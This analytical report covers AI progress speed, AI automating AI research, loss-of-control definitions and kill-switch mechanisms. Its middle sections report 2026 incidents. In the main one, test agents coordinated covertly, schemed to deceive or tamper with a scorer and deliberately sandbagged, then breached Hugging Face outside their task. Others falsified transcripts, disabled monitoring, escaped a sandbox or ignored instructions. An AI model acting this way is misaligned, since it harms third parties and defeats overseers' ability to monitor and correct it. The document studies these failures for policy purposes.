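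Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposed developing safeguards the way software companies develop products, by publishing a rough version, finding its faults and revising it often. He thought mature research on AI risks could easily take decades, which was too long to wait. His approach would shorten *L* considerably, but the rules would often be vague and poorly justified at first. It suits a company's own safety policy better than criminal law, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids.

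The pacing problem is also only partial, because existing laws against fraud, computer intrusion and negligence apply to a new model on the day it comes out. But these laws mostly punish or compensate after the event, which is little help when the harm is irreversible.

### Competition and the price of caution

A company that spends three extra months on tests falls further behind its rivals when AI improves quickly. If capability doubles every four months, the rivals' systems become about 1.7 times as capable during those three months, compared with about 1.3 times if it doubles every seven. Faster progress therefore makes each week of caution a greater competitive disadvantage, even if nobody becomes more reckless.

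The leading companies have little room to fall behind. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 four of them were within 25 points of each other on a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model in only about 53% of comparisons. A company with such a small lead may lose it by skipping one release.

This pressure has already changed at least one safety policy. *Doomsday tech*, a report by the news agency AFP published in Prothom Alo, says that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would dominate the industry. The argument may be correct, but every company can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will halt development.

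Companies do not always give in to the pressure. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the industry to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same weekend, OpenAI announced how much its agents were speeding up its research.

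### Dependence on systems that nobody understands well

A company that replaces its AI model every few months never gets to know a model's faults as well as a bank knows those of accounting software it has run for ten years. Yet the company may rely on each new model for more of its work. The danger is greatest where people stop practising the skills they would need if the model failed.

AI developers are the most advanced case, because they use their own models most heavily. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another automated system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach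 a person each week.

Fifty cases a week may be enough if the automated checks choose them well. But people then learn about the agents' behaviour mainly through other AI systems, and if those systems miss the same problems as the agents, people may not notice. OpenAI has acknowledged that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that progress in safety may not keep up. Wiener had a similar worry, that an operator could have a working switch but too little information to use it.

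### The claim that AI now builds AI

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This matters to the lag argument because the doubling time would shorten with each generation of models, while legislatures would take as long as ever to act.

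In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claimed that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said this process was starting across the industry. MINT Research reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed an open letter warning of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

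Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much research AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. When Claude leads (level 4), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it.

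OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people in its research organisation, but by mid-August the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the company's public prices. Yet more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

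None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics suggest.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. At Anthropic, that step is now human review of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI made half of the work of building a model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 54% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this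 very weak evidence.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside check on Amodei's claim, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's models would have improved at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI raised that to about twice the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's large share is recent.

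The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole industry has sped up as much as Anthropic, though rivals may also have better unreleased models.

Anthropic's estimate was slightly lower. In a risk report published in August, the company said AI had less than doubled its research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

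The difference between 1.97 and 2 is statistically meaningless, but it matters when a company's safety policy sets a threshold. METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report in May, finding that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

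Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended removing evidence from the report, saying the evidence might show other developers how to go faster.

### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research once and then add nothing more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers the stricter question of whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The paper calls this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

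In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

where *c* is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms, *e* is the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capability, and *r* is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings. To use invented values, let *c* be 0.8, *e* be 0.9 and *r* be 1.2. A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises capability by 0.8% and research effort by 0.72%, which leads to a further improvement of 0.86%. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process fades out. If *r* were 1.5, the further improvement would be 1.08% and each round would be larger.

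Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports, they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. Over a typical year's rise of 14 points, 9% a point compounds to about 3.3 times the productivity, while 15% compounds to about 7 times. The feedback loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, but they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

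This is consistent with METR's results. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast while the company keeps adding chips and staff, but the acceleration could still fade if it stopped adding them. Cunningham, who works at METR, published his paper in September, seven weeks before METR published its results for the newest unreleased models, so the 9% figure may already be too low.

Even a strong enough loop could stall. AI may speed up only some of the necessary work, which would cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, but further improvements to that process can never bring it below half of the original. Research may also run short of data or of computing power for experiments.

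The loop could also be narrow. AI might become superb at writing efficient code but remain mediocre at running a business or a court case. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common view that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Reed argues that automating research is not sufficient, because a system gets good at solving problems only by encountering them in the outside world, at the outside world's pace. This is reassuring about an AI lawyer or manager, but less so about an AI hacker, which can practise on copies of real software inside a data centre.

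Naam found that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks fell short of forecasts, which also counts against rapid self-improvement. If AI were already transforming research, we would expect it to be finishing much longer research tasks too. But his finding is about OpenAI and METR's is about Anthropic, so both could be right.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI capabilities can improve rapidly in the laboratory while their effects on society take decades to arrive. Companies have to build products around a new capability, and organisations have to change how they work before those products are much use. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. On this view, society has much more time to prepare than a chart of time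 horizons suggests. The economics blog Noahpinion similarly observed in September 2026 that AI had come to rival people at most mental tasks, yet daily life had hardly changed.

The argument is persuasive for job losses and for dependence on AI, which both require many organisations to adopt it. It is much weaker for harms that require only one user. A criminal group can use AI to attack hospitals before the hospitals have reorganised to use it themselves, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a company's own tests. Adoption inside AI companies has also been quick. OpenAI reports that its median researcher went from modest use of agents to daily use in under eight months.

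Slow adoption of AI may even favour attackers, because defenders are part of the society that is slow to adopt it. A hospital that takes ten years to benefit from AI in its wards may take as long to benefit from it in its security.

### Many small releases

Small, steady improvements let people find problems while they are still small. If companies held back for five years and then released everything at once, the shock would be greater. Safety researchers also learn things from current models that they could not learn from weaker ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, and compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from bacteria.

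Gradual release helps society adapt only if people learn from each model before the next one arrives. If twelve small improvements in a year add up to one large one, a safeguard that takes 18 months to develop will be just as far behind. The public also has to see each improvement, but companies use stronger models internally than they release, so society may be adapting to models that their developers have already surpassed.

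### Defenders with the same tools

AI can also help people build safeguards. OpenAI gives this as a reason to pursue automated research, since an automated researcher could work on alignment or help secure critical infrastructure. If AI doubled the speed of both capability research and work on safeguards, *L* and *d* would both halve, and the factor 2^(*L*/*d*) would not change.

AI cannot speed up every part of a safeguard equally. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months are technical work and the other 6 are approval and installation, which AI does not speed up. If AI doubles the speed of all technical work, the safeguard takes 12 months and the doubling time falls from four months to two. The factor then rises from 23 to 64, even though defenders use AI as skilfully as everyone else. To compensate, they would need either a much larger share of the effort or safeguards that need little approval.

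Safety research does not currently get a large share of the computing power used for AI research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety received 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI itself. The company called these figures conservative because when work helps safety and capability equally, it counts that work as capability research.

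Defenders may also get the best tools first if companies give them early access. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. Stanford HAI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by 3.3% in March 2026, so the advantage may be brief.

### Warnings from companies with shares to sell

Sceptics told AFP that frightening claims make AI look powerful and worth investing in. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public soon when their leaders issued their warnings. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific".

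A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount its unsupported claims, but it does not show that they are false. Anthropic's public statement about research speed was less alarming than its private report. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Companies that sell AI also have a commercial reason to call it safe, and chipmakers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed Amodei's plan, would lose business in a slowdown.

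### Forecasts of slower progress

Well-informed people have recently both underestimated and overestimated the speed of AI progress. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasts for OpenAI's real research tasks appear to have been too high, based on Naam's figures.

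Anthropic has described a future in which shortages of energy or chips cause progress to level off, though it considers this unlikely, The Decoder reported. Cunningham and colleagues also think limits on power and capital may slow the growth of computing capacity, on which better algorithms have historically depended. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, Infobae reports, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

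At the fast end, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. emptysqua.re estimates that METR's trend line will reach tasks that take an expert a month, at a 50% success rate, between 2027 and 2031. If a safeguard for systems that can do such tasks takes 18 months to build, work on it should start by mid-2026 for the systems to be covered at the end of 2027, but could wait until mid-2029 if they arrive in 2031.

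## What loss of control means and what the incidents of 2026 show

Loss of control is the harm that supporters of a kill switch fear most. For years the term described hypothetical scenarios. In November 2026 California used it in a lawsuit about events that had already happened. Whether those events count as loss of control depends on the definition.

### A definition in two parts

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible, according to a summary by the security association ASIS International. If a test agent starts deleting files and an engineer stops it ten minutes later, the agent was out of control for those ten minutes, but the incident doesn't meet the definition because regaining control was easy. A stolen model that the thief controls doesn't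 meet it either, even though the developer has lost control of that copy.

Rules for AI developers in California and the European Union cover loss of control, but official definitions differ on many points. A loose definition can lead officials to treat every disobedient agent as an emergency, and without an agreed definition they may miss a real early warning.

Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to do harm, though the two are easy to confuse. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes a clear case of misuse. In late October an attacker set an agent to work on the AI company Perplexity, hoping to reach frontier models through its cloud account. At its peak the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It failed to breach Perplexity but broke into two other companies. In one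 campaign it created 276 follow-up tasks for itself in under 20 hours. It needed very little supervision, but it was pursuing the goal its operator had chosen.

An ordinary malfunction is a failure to do a task properly, such as writing faulty code or giving misleading medical advice. The International AI Safety Report puts such failures in the same category as loss of control, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Loss of control differs because people can no longer intervene, whereas a hospital can switch off a program that gives bad advice.

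Gradual handover happens when people let AI make more and more decisions until they cannot easily go back to making those decisions themselves. For example, a bank might let a model approve loans and then dismiss the staff who used to do it. The model follows every instruction and the off switch works, but using it would leave the bank without the staff to approve loans. The International AI Safety Report lists threats to human autonomy separately, as a systemic risk, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

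Researchers usually name three conditions for loss of control. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. It must tend to act against what people intend. And it must have the access it needs, such as an internet connection or passwords. If any condition is missing, the danger is much smaller, so developers can work on each one separately. But the conditions affect one another, because a capable system may obtain access that nobody gave it.

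### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a practice program using one specified flaw. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on an isolated environment, called a sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet.

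OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its practice programs are impossible to break in the specified way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given one of these impossible tasks.

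On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the code that counts as proof of success, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. They therefore started joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group. The scorer did not check how the code was obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without doing any of this.

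The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online, and on 11 July began using them to get deeper into the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined, and at least one agent declined. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but that it would help the other agents.

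In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cites Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

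### Nine days from attack to containment

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended together early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out but not who was responsible.

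OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, but it was about a different problem. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own internal systems. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and began containing the damage. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had missed.

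The California Department of Justice writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI, however, its staff were already investigating the internal alert when they contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the attack several days before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

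OpenAI could have learned of the incident much earlier. An internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May, eight weeks before the company contained the incident. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents again using the internal service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service failed on 4 July, and responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board by another method.

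Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. They also show that a stop gives limited protection. OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July but restarted them before its incident leaders understood that the agents were working together. It had repaired the damaged software but had not changed the behaviour that caused the damage.

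### How much the investigators could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove confidential material from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for them to read in the time available, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies from these agents but could not rule them out, and they did find errors and overly charitable summaries.

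About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but acknowledged that larger falsifications would be harder to spot. The number of agents and the sequence of events are fairly well established, because the message board and the transcripts can be checked against each other. Claims about why the agents acted are less certain, because they rest mostly on the agents' written reasoning.

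The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A breach that exposes a few datasets is weak evidence of whether the same agents would have shut down a hospital if that had helped them pass.

### Other incidents at OpenAI

An earlier attack came to light only after the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents published more than 2,000 packages on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and ran their own code on the servers of a related documentation site. In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) covered a report linking the campaign to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI ya tenía agentes fuera de control en mayo* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, dates the packages to 11 May and says that RubyGems had to suspend new registrations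 and that OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement. The post relies on another outlet for these details.

Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). California's complaint also alleges access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the other alleged targets.

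California claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September. That count is even harder to interpret, because an episode may be anything from cheating on a test to a break-in.

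A later case, on 20 September, went better. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company had found a fourth case of unauthorised access. Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Agents have improvised message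 boards outside OpenAI too. Wijk and colleagues cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests.

Some of the newest cases involve products in ordinary use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's Muse reminded an employee to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though the employee had never given it permission to read the message. More than two dozen internal posts at Meta reported unprompted actions by Muse. Meta called the actions isolated incidents and blamed several on hallucinations, false outputs that a model presents as fact.

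The same article reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on employees' accounts at NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. One bot's owner told it four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. None of the attempts reached employee data. NewCore has a commercial interest in such stories, but a bot ignoring four direct instructions is easier to interpret as evidence than a case where the motive is disputed.

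The article also mentions that Google's Gemini agents "were used in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit". The wording leaves open whether a person was directing them, which would make the case misuse.

### How long discovery took

| Case | When it began | When the developer noticed | Who noticed first | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | from April | disclosed 30 July | Anthropic, by its own account | unclear |
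| RubyGems | 11 May | unclear; public link in September | RubyGems | RubyGems suspended new registrations |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | Hugging Face | many runs ended on 12 July; Hugging Face cut access on 13 July |
| OpenAI's internal systems, later attack | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | within minutes | OpenAI | human reviewers, about two hours later |
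| Meta's Muse | unclear | unclear | Meta employees | unclear |
| xAI's Grok Bot | late 2026 | unclear | NewCore | the attempts failed |
| Gemini and the nonprofit | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

The time it takes to stop a system includes noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took eight days to notice a problem and another day to connect it with Hugging Face. The agents had gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours, so even a switch that worked instantly would have been used a week too late to prevent this.

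If the complaint is accurate, the delay on 20 September had a different cause. OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes and spent nearly all of the two hours deciding what to do and doing it. Better monitoring would hardly have shortened the delay. An automatic stop might have, but it would also have interrupted some harmless runs.

When outsiders notice first, they can usually protect only themselves. Hugging Face could block the agents from its servers, but it could not stop them from attacking someone else. For a week it did not know whom to call, so a shutdown order would have had no clear recipient.

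The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it cannot include incidents that nobody has discovered. This problem may get worse. According to the complaint described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, OpenAI published research supporting its earlier warning that more capable models are harder to supervise.

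### Arguments over what the incidents prove

The most serious cases happened in tests. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, removed safeguards, given many of the agents impossible tasks and used a sandbox with security flaws. The company says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but they thought one of the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often a public chatbot would attack a company.

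Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He described it as somewhat cautious and mainly interested in mapping what it could do. On this reading, the agents were trying hard to pass a test, which explains their behavior without assuming that they wanted power or meant harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also rejects talk of rogue machines. He called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose civil penalties. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

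These objections mostly explain how the agents were able to attack, but they do not show that anyone asked them to. The instructions limited the agents to one specified flaw in a practice program, and the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The systems they entered belonged to a real company with real customers. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

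The absence of malice is only partly reassuring, because a system that causes harm to finish its task could do so in any job where breaking the rules helps. Impossible tasks are also common outside tests. An office agent might need a file that someone has deleted. In a similar case in May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet from documents it could not open. It tried to break through its restrictions, although nobody had asked it to hack anything.

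OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the group that carried out the attack. About 1,200 used the message board, and nearly all of those took part. This suggests that the tendency to misbehave depended heavily on the situation, and that testing agents one at a time could miss it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and might be the last. There is good evidence that it was a serious warning. Her suggestion that it might be the last is a prediction, and the cases that surfaced in the following months count somewhat against it, unless future systems become much better at hiding.

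### Which cases meet the definition

The Hugging Face breach largely meets the first part of the definition, because from 8 July to 20 July nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew the extent of what they were doing. A strict reader could object that OpenAI still had control and failed to use it, since its staff could have ended the runs at any moment. The staff faced the problem Wiener described, which is knowing when to use the switch.

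The breach does not meet the second part. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the runs ended. OpenAI began containing the agents within a day of its alert. Regaining control was still not trivial, because on 19 July a new group of agents recovered administrator access using material earlier agents left behind, and OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems.

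If California's account is right, the training run of 20 September met the first part for about two hours, but not the second. The RubyGems campaign and the German forum case also appear to meet only the first part. Anthropic's three breaches are harder to classify. If a misconfigured test pointed a model at a real organisation, the model may have been following its instructions, in which case the main fault was human error. Muse's invented outputs were ordinary malfunctions. Its reading of a private message and Grok Bot's repeated attempts were unauthorised actions, but people could still disconnect both systems.

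In terms of the three conditions, the Hugging Face agents were capable of breaking into a well-defended company, acted against their instructions and gained the access they needed. The incident did not test whether they could have kept running after OpenAI tried to stop them. An agent that had copied its model's weights to someone else's computers before 20 July would have matched the full definition much more closely.

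## How an AI system can be shut down

A running AI system needs electricity, chips and a copy of the model's weights. To act on the world, it also needs software that connects it to tools and networks. People can stop it by taking away any one of these. A powerful model runs on many computers at once, so there is rarely a single switch that turns it off (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). How well a shutdown works depends mostly on who controls these resources and whether they know which ones the system is using.

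### Six levels of intervention

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort kill switches by the part of the system they act on. Each part has an *intervention owner*, the organisation with technical control over it, which may not be the company that developed the AI. The owner can usually act narrowly or broadly. The table applies this scheme to six levels.

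| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who can take it | What else the broad action stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | disconnect one chip | cut the power to a whole building | data-centre operator, electricity supplier | every other job on that hardware |
| Data centre | isolate one group of servers | close the site | data-centre operator | the work of all its other customers |
| Cloud account | revoke one agent's credentials | suspend the whole account | cloud provider, account holder | the customer's websites and databases |
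| Model service | refuse one job or one user | withdraw the model for everyone | the company running the model | every product built on the model |
| Agent software | end one session | disable the harness for all users | the company running the harness | unrelated tasks, some half finished |
| Network | block one internet address | disconnect many networks | network operators | everything else on those networks |

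A broader shutdown is not always more effective. Closing a data centre could interrupt hundreds of businesses while the agent keeps running at another site. Data centres also have backup systems that protect workloads during an outage, as The Indian Express notes, so cutting the mains supply may not stop the agent.

A narrow action does less damage but requires better information. To revoke an agent's credentials, the owner must know which credentials it is using. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would have to find out before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who can do that and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. For a week in July, Hugging Face could not determine where an incident was coming from.

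A legal order can stop an AI system only if people comply, because it can only require the owner to act or make further use of the model unlawful. In 2026 the US government used export rules to make Anthropic suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not separate American users from others, so it cut off everyone.

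Sometimes an AI system could technically be shut down, but nobody has clear authority to do it. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that the legal scholar Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80% had no usable way to stop the system. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical, which would be about 64% of all the incidents. That figure depends heavily on what he counts as a usable way to stop a system.

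### Throttling, suspending, shutting down and deleting

- *Throttling* slows a system or removes some of its abilities. A bank might limit an agent to ten payments an hour, or let it prepare payments but not send them.
- *Suspending* halts a system in a state from which it can resume.
- *Shutting down* ends the running processes. The weights stay in storage, so someone can start the model again, but an agent may lose its place in the task.
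- *Deleting* erases the weights. It is irreversible if no other copies exist, and it has no effect on copies that someone else holds.

Deleting an AI model can destroy evidence. After the July breach, OpenAI moved the affected versions of its research model into restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Investigators could still study the model.

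None of these actions reverses what the system has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and staff who see no activity on a screen could think the problem is over. In guidance published in August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stop the agents' processes.

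A sudden stop can also cause damage. If an agent is stopped halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new database, some appointments may be missing from both the old database and the new one. Suspending the agent is better in this case because staff can later let it finish under supervision.

### A customer misusing a hosted model

Suppose a customer of an AI company uses the company's model to write ransomware. The model runs on computers that the company controls or rents, and every request arrives through an identifiable account. Within seconds, the company can refuse the request, end the session or close the account. At worst, a mistaken shutdown interrupts the customer's legitimate work until the company reopens the account.

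Commercial products offer similar steps. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft claims that the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it.

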